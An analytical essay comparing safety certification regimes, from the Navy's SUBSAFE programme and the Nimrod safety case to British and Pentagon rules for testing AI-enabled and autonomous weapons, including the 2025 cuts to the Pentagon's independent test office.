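The Navy already had reason to worry about the joints. About 3,000 of Thresher's joints were silver-brazed instead of welded and had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard. If those joints were typical, about 400 of the untested ones were substandard too, but the Navy let Thresher sail.

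Investigators also found poor specifications, shipbuilding and maintenance, and missing records of work on the submarine. They concluded that the Navy's risk management had not advanced as fast as its submarines.

### What counts as evidence

The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the accident and limited it to two aims: keeping the sea out of the hull, and ensuring that the crew can control a flood and return to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The strict rules are affordable because shipyards apply them only to equipment that could flood the submarine or that the crew would need to recover from a flood.

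The Navy demands objective quality evidence for that equipment, meaning a statement of fact about quality that is based on observations, measurements or tests and that other people can verify. To certify a welded joint, for example, a shipyard needs a qualified welding procedure, a welder who has passed a test in that procedure, and calibrated instruments. Inspectors may then X-ray the joint, and the people responsible sign for the work. A skilled welder's word that the joint is sound does not count as evidence. An estimate that the joint has a one-in-a-million chance of failing does not count either, because people usually cannot verify such a figure.

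If the record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the joint, even though it may be perfect. The shipyard has to produce new evidence, for instance by testing the joint again, before the submarine can be certified.

An admiral grants the first certificate near the end of construction, which usually takes about five years. The Navy must then maintain the certification for the rest of the submarine's life. Anyone who opens up a certified part must record the work, sign for it and supply evidence that the part is sound again. Inspectors periodically check whether critical parts have worn or corroded too much for the submarine to keep diving to its full test depth.

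### Who can refuse

The Navy divides SUBSAFE decisions among three offices because good evidence does little if the person judging it also has to deliver the submarine on time. A programme manager controls cost and schedule but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office enforces the rules on both. A manager who is running late therefore cannot decide that an unapproved valve is good enough. The Osprey's programme office, by contrast, both managed the aircraft and kept the list of its unresolved hazards.

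Leveson adds that the Navy's arrangement works only because senior leaders support SUBSAFE when programme managers complain that it will stop them delivering submarines. Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, wanted NASA to have a permanent process instead of depending on such support. Once cost and schedule pressures returned, he told Congress, "I don't think we want to rely upon the intervention of management", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. SUBSAFE is permanent, but the Navy's leaders can still suspend it, and they once did.

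The Navy also audits the people who enforce the rules. Until 1986 auditors examined only individual ships. That year the Navy decided it had become complacent and began auditing every level of the programme, including headquarters, every two years. An audit team has 20 to 30 members, about four-fifths of them from other SUBSAFE sites. The auditors look for violations without assigning blame, which gives a shipyard less reason to hide its mistakes.

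Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set the technical requirements, explained SUBSAFE to Congress after the Columbia accident in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). In a lecture reported by the U.S. Navy, he said of long periods without accidents, "So you get complacent and guess what happens? You get another tragedy." Annual training for SUBSAFE staff includes a film about Thresher.

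### Submarine losses before and after

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* lists the American submarines lost outside combat up to 2010. Her account of SUBSAFE may be biased because she admires the program and relied on naval officers for information about it, but this is less of a concern for the list, since the loss of a submarine is hard to omit.

| Period | Length | Losses outside combat | Average |
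|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1945 | 31 years | 12 | One every 2.6 years |
| 1946 to April 1963 | 17 years | 3, including Thresher | One every 6 years |
| June 1963 to 2010 | 47 years | 1 (Scorpion, not certified) | One in 47 years |

The usual comparison is between one submarine loss every three years before SUBSAFE and no loss of a certified submarine since. This overstates the programme's effect, because the loss rate had already fallen. The period from 1946 to 1963 is a fairer baseline. At that period's rate, the Navy would have expected about eight more losses by 2010, with about a 0.3 per cent chance of one or none.

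But three losses are too few to establish the earlier rate. If the Navy had been unlucky, and its true rate was one loss in 17 years, the chance of at most one loss by 2010 would have been 24 per cent. Submarines and crew training also improved in other ways after 1963, so the change cannot all be due to SUBSAFE.

An accident in 2005 is more direct evidence that SUBSAFE works. USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on, which killed one sailor and badly damaged the bow. The pressure hull held, and the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks, which had failed on Thresher, worked. The submarine returned to port under its own power.

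USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 without a SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy wanted to shorten overhauls because of Cold War pressure. In 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, approved a reduced overhaul for Scorpion and postponed the inspections. The submarine did not get the new valve controls and emergency blow system that the Navy had considered necessary after Thresher sank. SUBSAFE had contributed to overhaul delays, because its high standards had made seawater piping and other critical parts scarce.

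Even so, skipping SUBSAFE may not have caused the loss. A later study of the wreckage found that one of Scorpion's own torpedoes had probably exploded inside the torpedo room. SUBSAFE does not cover weapons safety, so certification would probably not have prevented the explosion, though better emergency equipment might have made a difference.

Scorpion is still important evidence about competition, because the Navy postponed safety work partly because of the Cold War, less than four years after making that work compulsory. The Navy reaffirmed SUBSAFE after the loss and kept it through the rest of the Cold War, so competition weakened the programme but did not end it.

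### The Nimrod's safety case

Britain instead used a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The armed forces had little experience with safety cases. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, dates the military's safety case system to 2002, when the Nimrod had been flying for about 30 years.

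BAE Systems, one of Britain's largest defence companies, prepared the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team prepared the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

After Nimrod XV230 burned on 2 September 2006, the defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. In his review, published in October 2009, he identified two dangers that a careful safety case would have found. One was a duct that carried hot air from the engines, and the other was equipment that engineers had added for refuelling in flight. Fuel that escaped during refuelling could catch fire if it reached the duct. Extracts in Parallel Project Training's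 *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* show that he considered the safety case the best opportunity to find design flaws that had "lain dormant for years".

BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. If BAE was right, nobody can be certain that a better safety case would have saved the crew. But the safety case was supposed to identify serious hazards whether or not they had caused an accident, and it missed these.

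Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case failed because the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. He wrote that the work therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise" (quoted by the defence news site Bruxelles2, 2009).

Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about a rare fire. A fleet that averaged one such fire every 40 years would still have a 47 per cent chance of flying for 30 years without one. Some of the Nimrod's record also came from before engineers added the refuelling equipment, and that part could not show that the modified aircraft was safe.

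SUBSAFE also relies on forms and signatures, but its forms record tests that a submarine can fail. A bad ultrasound result or a missing record prevents certification. The people preparing the Nimrod's safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, so a gap in the analysis could look like unfinished paperwork instead of an unknown danger. A safety case is useful evidence only if its authors were prepared to find the aircraft unsafe and somebody would then have grounded it.

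Money and divided responsibility made that less likely. According to a newspaper report copied in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, Haddon-Cave found that the ministry had sacrificed safety to cut costs. He named ten people, five from the ministry and five from BAE and QinetiQ. The ministry's project team both supported the Nimrod in service and helped prepare the argument that it was safe. QinetiQ's role was to advise, whereas the Navy's safety office can enforce SUBSAFE's rules.

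Officers' interest in reliable equipment did not protect the people who died on XV230, even though they belonged to the same armed forces that had accepted the risk.

### Britain's new aviation regulator

Britain responded by separating the people who judge an aircraft's safety from the people who keep it in service. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations. (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives the total as 90.) The recommendations included an independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer, which became the Military Aviation Authority. The ministry also agreed to appoint duty holders, named people with personal responsibility for the risks of flying, and to set up a new system for investigating accidents.

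Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and "home-grown". The new name could lead writers to look for ways the aircraft might fail, when they might otherwise look mainly for reasons to approve it. A regulator could still collect long documents that nobody questions. Its independence helps only if it is willing to restrict or ground an aircraft when the evidence is missing.

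### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two terms. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads rapidly to others. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, later applied the theory to accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons.

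Thresher fits Perrow's description well, because one leak led to the loss of electrical power, the reactor and the means of surfacing. His theory predicts that other nuclear submarines would keep having such accidents however carefully the Navy managed them. SUBSAFE's record counts against that prediction, at least for flooding. But some of the Navy's remedies loosened the coupling Perrow warned about. New controls let the crew close seawater valves from one central panel, so a leak would be less likely to disable everything else.

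The Nimrod's refuelling equipment and hot-air duct also interacted unexpectedly. Perrow's theory explains why such a hazard could be hard to notice. But Haddon-Cave believed competent engineers could have found it in four years, and the theory doesn't explain why they couldn't have.

High reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that some organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents. These organisations agree that safety matters, learn from near misses, have backups, and let experienced people on the spot make decisions. The theory predicts that SUBSAFE would succeed and that the Nimrod would run into trouble, because the people responsible for its safety case were complacent. *Machine Failing* notes that researchers have cited American submariners as an example of high reliability.

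However, the theory is less helpful for recognising a reliable organisation before an accident. One of its founders, Karlene Roberts, proposed counting how many times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. The Nimrod force might well have passed that test the day before XV230 burned. SUBSAFE also differs from the model in an important way by giving people on the spot little freedom to depart from written procedures.

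Dulac and colleagues doubt that the theory would hold in war. The researchers behind it watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when launching and landing aircraft safely was the main purpose of an exercise and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. In combat, speed may matter more than safety. The Scorpion case supports their doubt, because even the Cold War led the Navy to relax its rules.

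They also point out that the organisations in these studies understood their technology almost completely. One study found that their members "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but nobody can yet claim that about a large neural network.

### A model that inspectors cannot take apart

SUBSAFE inspectors can check a submarine joint by joint because they can say what a good joint looks like and how it should behave in the finished boat. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on system safety, explains that engineers who study a system one part at a time assume each part works the same way alone as it does with the others. That assumption does not hold for a neural network. Engineers can read every number inside it exactly, but no single number is sound or faulty. The same number may help the network recognise a truck in one image and ignore a tree in another.

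Testers can still collect verifiable facts about what the whole model does. They might record that it correctly identified 980 of 1,000 vehicles in a set of photographs, but that result only describes its performance on those photographs. To say how often the model would fail on a new battlefield, they would need the kind of probability estimate that SUBSAFE excludes, and measuring very rare errors would take an impractical number of tests.

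SUBSAFE's rules on materials are easier to adapt. A developer can keep a record of the training data and of every version of the model, and a military unit can check that the version on its drones is the one testers approved. The check would reveal an accidental substitution or an enemy's tampering, but not a fault in the approved version.

Maintenance would be much harder for AI systems than for submarines. After a repair, a submarine mechanic can list the joints that the work disturbed and retest those. Testers can't list what retraining changed in a neural network, so they would have to repeat every important test. Slow certification is practical for submarines because they serve for decades, but a commander who expects a better model in three months has more reason to skip it.

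A military can create an independent safety office, audit headquarters and refuse systems that lack evidence of safety, even when those systems use neural networks. But the office would first have to decide what evidence is enough. Too high a standard would block even useful, low-risk systems, but the office would repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod if it accepted a long report that didn't show the system was safe.

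SUBSAFE's second aim suggests a partial solution. The Navy tries to prevent leaks, but it also certifies the equipment that brings a submarine to the surface after one. Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about lifeboats, which shipbuilders can provide without knowing everything that might sink a ship. Designers could likewise put a learned model inside a system with simpler safeguards that inspectors can check, such as a switch that keeps a drone's weapon unarmed outside a set area. They would not need to predict every mistake the model might make.

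The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* supports this approach. It argues that the most successful complex systems of the past were simple and used rigorous, straightforward processes, and it gives the prevention of accidental nuclear detonations as an example. The approach works best for harms that a simple device can detect. A switch can stop a drone from firing outside its permitted area, but it cannot detect whether a man inside that area is holding a rake or a rifle.

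### Britain's rules for dependable AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that AI researchers and policymakers had not yet absorbed what aviation and healthcare had learned about software. In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted rules for military AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, also known as JSP 936. They cover uses from identifying objects in surveillance images to language models in personnel departments, but exclude low-risk office tools.

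Several of the rules address problems that SUBSAFE and the Nimrod review identified. Projects must establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled system, and confidence in the system must match how heavily users rely on it. If the ministry buys a civilian robot that uses AI, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the designers expected and test the AI for any loss of performance. Evidence must remain adequate throughout the system's life.

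The rules are much more flexible than SUBSAFE's when evidence is missing. The ministry describes them as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to follow them are still in development. A project that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing and managing the extra risk. The officials who are responsible for the risk also judge whether the evidence is good enough.

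This flexibility is reasonable because if Britain required complete, part-by-part evidence, it could field almost no learned models, even ones whose mistakes would do little harm. The ministry also worries about obstructing research. But the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case judged their own evidence too. The new rules will offer more protection if the risk owner is independent of the project rather than also responsible for meeting its delivery date.

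The ministry has started applying the rules. UK Defence Journal reported in 2025 that each of its major organisations had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) list the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the first to apply the rules. They also record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and needs money for training and technical assurance. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook that, in the view of the law firm Burges Salmon, indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence about their systems.

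Outsiders may find it hard to tell how strictly officials apply all this. The toolkit for assessing ethical risks is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide developed with the ministry's scientists. Under the public rules, officials "should" record why they chose AI over an existing technology for components with major risks, but this is not among the things they "must" do. A project team could therefore omit a record that investigators would want after an accident.

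## The Pentagon's independent test office

Britain's rules for military AI let the official responsible for a risk also judge the evidence about it. For major American weapons, federal law gives part of that judgement to an outsider, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Congress created the office, known as DOT&E, in 1983, and in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut most of its civilian posts. Its recent history shows how well a legal safeguard holds up when leaders want weapons sooner.

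### Why Congress wanted an outsider

By 1983 the services already had testers who did not work for a weapon's developers. The National Academies trace them to 1971, when Congress began to require reports on operational tests and the deputy defence secretary told each service to put a separate field command in charge of testing. But each command reported to the chief of its own service, so a general who had asked Congress to pay for a weapon could also oversee the people judging whether it worked.

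The Army wanted the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying jets. Its radar, adapted from a fighter jet's, had trouble picking out targets close to the ground. The Army ordered production in 1982, before it had finished testing the gun and despite poor results in early trials. At one demonstration that year, the guns reportedly swung towards the spectators. The gun's supporters treated such failures as faults that engineers could fix during production.

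The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent test office the following year. Two Democratic members of Congress, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), list the gun's test failures and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam among the reasons. The first director did not take up the post until 1985. That summer, after a more realistic round of tests, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, concluded that the Sergeant York was too small an improvement on existing weapons to justify its cost. He cancelled it after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

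The dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, peaked after Congress had created the office, and led to a separate law. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Pentagon's test staff, wanted to fire Soviet-type anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in battle. The Army resisted. Burton complained that in early tests it filled the fuel tanks with water and left out live ammunition, so the vehicle could not burn or explode as it might in battle. In 1986 Congress required realistic live-fire tests, and the Army later gave the Bradley more armour and liners that catch flying fragments. The office's director has monitored live-fire tests since 1994.

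### What the director can and cannot do

The director can approve or refuse a test plan and its budget. Under the U.S. Code, the director also decides how many copies of the weapon the Pentagon must buy for the tests, so a programme manager cannot supply only two drones to test a system meant to control forty.

The contractor's employees may not help run the test unless they would also support the weapon in combat. The director can send observers to both the preparations and the test, and can demand any Pentagon records the work requires. A computer simulation alone does not satisfy the requirement for an operational test.

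Afterwards the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees in Congress receive the same text as the defence secretary, who may add comments but cannot change it. Full production cannot begin until the committees have the report. The director must also pass any safety concerns to the programme manager promptly, and list in an annual report when programmes departed from their test plans.

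However, the director cannot veto production or fielding. The Pentagon did not approve full production of the F-35 until March 2024, after its makers had delivered more than 900 aircraft under the looser rules for initial production. Programmes pay for their own operational tests, which gives managers a financial reason to want fewer of them. The law requires the director to assess a weapon's effectiveness and suitability in combat, so a favourable report need not cover the harm the weapon might do to allies or civilians.

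### The order of May 2025

On 27 May, Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense order *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Officials had seven days to send dismissal notices to the other civilians and end all contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

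Accounts of the cut differ because some count all staff and others count only authorised civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a staff of 94 before the order, including military personnel, so a limit of 45 would remove about half. Authorised civilian posts fell by 76 per cent, from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled when Hegseth acted.

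The office has since regained some posts, though unevenly. The table uses figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation. The rows for individual areas leave out the director's front office and two directorates that the office abolished.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
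| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The charge of duplication is partly true. The services' own commands run the operational tests, and the director's staff mostly check their plans and results. The office had also taken on programmes that the law did not explicitly require it to oversee, and GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But Congress had created the duplication on purpose, after the services' commands had done this work for twelve years without outside checks.

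Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who wrote the 2026 letter, warned in October 2025 that the cut put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). They also complain that the Pentagon has never produced an analysis to justify the cut. Congress asked for a report on how the cut had affected testing, but the office missed the 60-day deadline and still had not sent one by May 2026.

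The promised savings of $300 million are about 0.02 per cent of the Pentagon's proposed $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Congressional negotiators agreed on $336 million for test activities, including the office, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. That was $18 million more than the White House had requested. A request of $318 million is hard to reconcile with a saving of $300 million, though the account also pays for other testing.

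The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. Ending the contractors' support also cut the staff off from a central store of test data for about two months. These officers have an interest in saying that they need more colleagues, and GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cut. It would be hard to identify one so soon, because if nobody checks a test properly, there may be no record of what it missed.

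### The oversight list, AI and the annual reports

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. It had not fallen below 237 in the previous four years. Some programmes were removed because they had finished their tests or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the staff cuts do not explain every removal. The office decided that it no longer needed to watch the rest. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group that archives the lists, reports a fall from 251 to 152.

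The Army's new rifle was one of the programmes that lost operational-test oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the office will still review the rifle's live-fire tests and that the Army can run its own operational trials. The services tested weapons in roughly this way before 1983, and a scandal over an earlier rifle was one of those that led Congress to change the system.

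The office's oversight list has always included few programmes that use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips many usual steps. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. Action officers feared that the services might choose the faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The director can bring such a programme under the full rules by designating it as major, but the office then needs staff to do the additional work.

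The cut also affected the office's capacity to deal with AI. One of the two abolished directorates handled policy and emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space recruited faster than the rest of the office. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, took the cut as a signal for much faster AI adoption without the checks that have existed since the 1980s. The order does not mention AI, so her reading of the motive is an inference. Whatever the motive, a small staff that lacks an electronic warfare specialist is unlikely to have an AI specialist for every system that uses a learned model.

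Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. It sent its 2025 report to Congress on 13 March 2026 (DOT&E, 2026), six weeks after the legal deadline. On 30 July the director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon justified this by saying that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). Henninger had promised at her nomination hearing to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

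The Pentagon's worry is plausible, since software can now compare thousands of pages for weaknesses that no single page reveals. But the law already lets the director send Congress a restricted report on sensitive findings, as long as a version that needs no restriction goes with it. POGO argues that removing the reports breaks that rule and another that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. The restriction also gave little protection against spies, because on 17 August anyone who knew a report's web address could still open it.

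### Whether testing causes the delays

Hegseth's order rests partly on a claim that oversight slows delivery. In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned a team to examine a similar complaint, that testers were adding cost and time to programmes. The team found no significant evidence that they typically did. The same year, the test office reviewed why 67 programmes had run late. In most of them, tests had revealed that the weapon did not perform as it should. Problems with running the tests, such as an unavailable range, were much less common. The test office had an obvious interest in that result, but the acquisition chief was responsible for delivering weapons and had less reason to excuse the testers.

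In 2015, GAO found that 42 of the 454 programmes the office had overseen since 2010, or about 9 per cent, had involved a significant dispute between the office and the services over operational testing. Some of those disputes added expense and delay, and the services may have been right in some of them. The director does not have to deliver the weapon, and so can ask for another month of trials without bearing the expense or delay.

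Counting the causes of delay cannot fully settle whether testing delays programs, because the answer depends on what people call a cause. If a test reveals that a radio fails in the rain and engineers take a year to repair it, the test office will blame the delay on the radio. A manager could reply that without the test, troops would have had the radios a year earlier, and most of the radios would have worked most of the time. Whether the year was wasted depends on how much harm the fault would have done. The studies do show that abolishing tests would save time mostly by leaving faults in place.

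Testing late can cause avoidable delay, as the Navy's touch screens and Ding's other cases showed. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's rules for the programmes that account for most of its weapons spending largely did not reflect good practice, such as involving testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Carrying out the recommendations would probably speed up delivery more safely than cutting the test office, though programmes would need more testers at the start.

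These studies mostly concern large weapons that take many years to build. Six months of operational testing adds about 3 per cent to a fifteen-year programme, but would use up half the useful life of drone software that its makers replace every year. The objection that testing causes delay may therefore be stronger for AI-enabled systems than it was for the F-35, and the office would need quicker tests that it can repeat with each version.

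### Independence and its weak point

A programme can run many tests and learn little if it chooses the wrong conditions. Suppose a targeting aid makes a dangerous error in one of every 20 encounters in heavy dust, and never in clear air. Sixty trials in dust would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the problem, while 600 in clear air would never reveal it and would produce a longer, more reassuring report. A manager with a delivery date has a reason to choose clear days, even without intending to deceive anyone. Burton's complaint about the water in the Bradley's fuel tanks was also about the choice of test conditions.

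Independence also affects who learns of a bad result. The director's finding that the Osprey was not suitable for service reached Congress in 2000, whereas the warnings about Patriot crews went to commands that could ignore them. Independent testers can still choose poor test conditions or lack the expertise to notice a fault, but they have no stake in defending the weapon.

A Senate defence bill would reduce this separation for autonomous weapons. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would make the head of a planned robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, and would also let that officer buy some prototypes. The officer might learn quickly from trials, but would be judging purchases made by the same command. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July 2026 in protest at the war with Iran, and it is not law.

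The office's independence is well protected on paper. The director can go straight to the defence secretary without anyone's approval, and only the president can remove the director, and must give Congress the reasons. Hegseth cut the staff and appointed an acting director, Carroll Quade, from the Navy's own test organisation, without needing to change any of these protections. Quade had relevant experience, but the Senate had not confirmed him for the post, and he was still signing as acting director in March 2026. The order also removed the senior deputies, who had ranked level with two-star generals when they argued with the services. Henninger is trying to create lower-grade supervisory posts to replace them.

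The U.S. Code entitles the director to "sufficient professional staff" but does not set a number, so a secretary can decide that 30 civilians are enough. After the cut, Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department* argues that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient administration to follow such requirements and must rely on investigations, its control of money and, ultimately, impeachment.

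Congress may soon be more willing to use those powers. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), which puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon. He could press for a minimum number of staff or add fast-track programmes to the office's mandate. Rebuilding its expertise would take longer, because specialists who left in 2025 may not want to return to jobs that another secretary could abolish in a week.

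## Testing an AI-enabled weapon under Pentagon rules

Suppose a contractor offers the US Army a small armed drone that searches a road for enemy tanks. A learned model classifies each vehicle in the camera's view, and the drone dives at anything classified as a tank. If the drone counts as a major programme, the independent test director must approve its operational test plan. A directive on autonomy in weapons, a standard for judging hazards, and newer guidance on testing AI determine what the tests should show.

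### Who has to approve the drone

The Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a person, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The imagined drone is semi-autonomous if a soldier watches the video and marks one tank for it to follow and hit. The same drone, with the same camera and model, is autonomous if the soldier launches it over the road and leaves it to find a tank.

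Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it meets a specific exemption, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research and engineering for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The directive calls for designs that let people exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that it has never required a "human in the loop".

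The exemptions from senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons, cyber weapons and some defensive weapons, such as a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship while a sailor supervises it. Exempt weapons must still be tested. The exemption gives the contractor a reason to keep a step where a soldier clicks to approve a target, but that step may not make the drone much safer. If the model marks a tractor as a target and a tired soldier approves it, the strike still kills the driver. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado also had the final say over whether to fire.

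The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Legislative text collected in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length. Congress would then learn of a hasty waiver while the weapon was still new, although the requirement would not prevent the waiver.

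The directive calls for verification (checking that engineers built the system to its specification) and validation (checking that the system suits its real task). Tests must be realistic and show that the drone works against an enemy who adapts. The drone must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and break off or ask an operator for help if it cannot. After a change to the system, testers must check that the safety features still work. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that commanders and operators must follow weapon safety rules as well as the law of war.

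These requirements are sensible, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. The 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to issue a new version within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. One aim of the reviews is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026).

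In late July, while the update was still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline. If it did not, the 2023 text still applies to the drone. Annual reviews should keep the rules closer to the technology, although a weapon that takes three years to develop could face three versions of them.

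Guidance written specifically for AI is more recent. In December 2024 the Pentagon's test office issued a manual that programmes must follow for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In February 2025 the department's research and engineering office published an advisory guidebook on developmental testing. Under both, testing of a learned model continues throughout its life. The manual was less than six months old when Hegseth ordered the cut in the test office's staff. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the detailed guidance may change.

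### The grid of severity and probability

The military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon amended it in 2023. Engineers using it list each hazard, estimate the severity and likelihood of the resulting accident, and look up the combination in a grid. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. The percentages below are the standard's example figures for the chance of an accident during one item's life.

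| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

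The resulting rating determines who may accept the risk. The service's top acquisition official can accept a "high" risk, the executive who oversees a group of programmes can accept a "serious" one, and the programme manager can accept anything lower. The Osprey's gearbox hazards were rated "serious" on the same scale.

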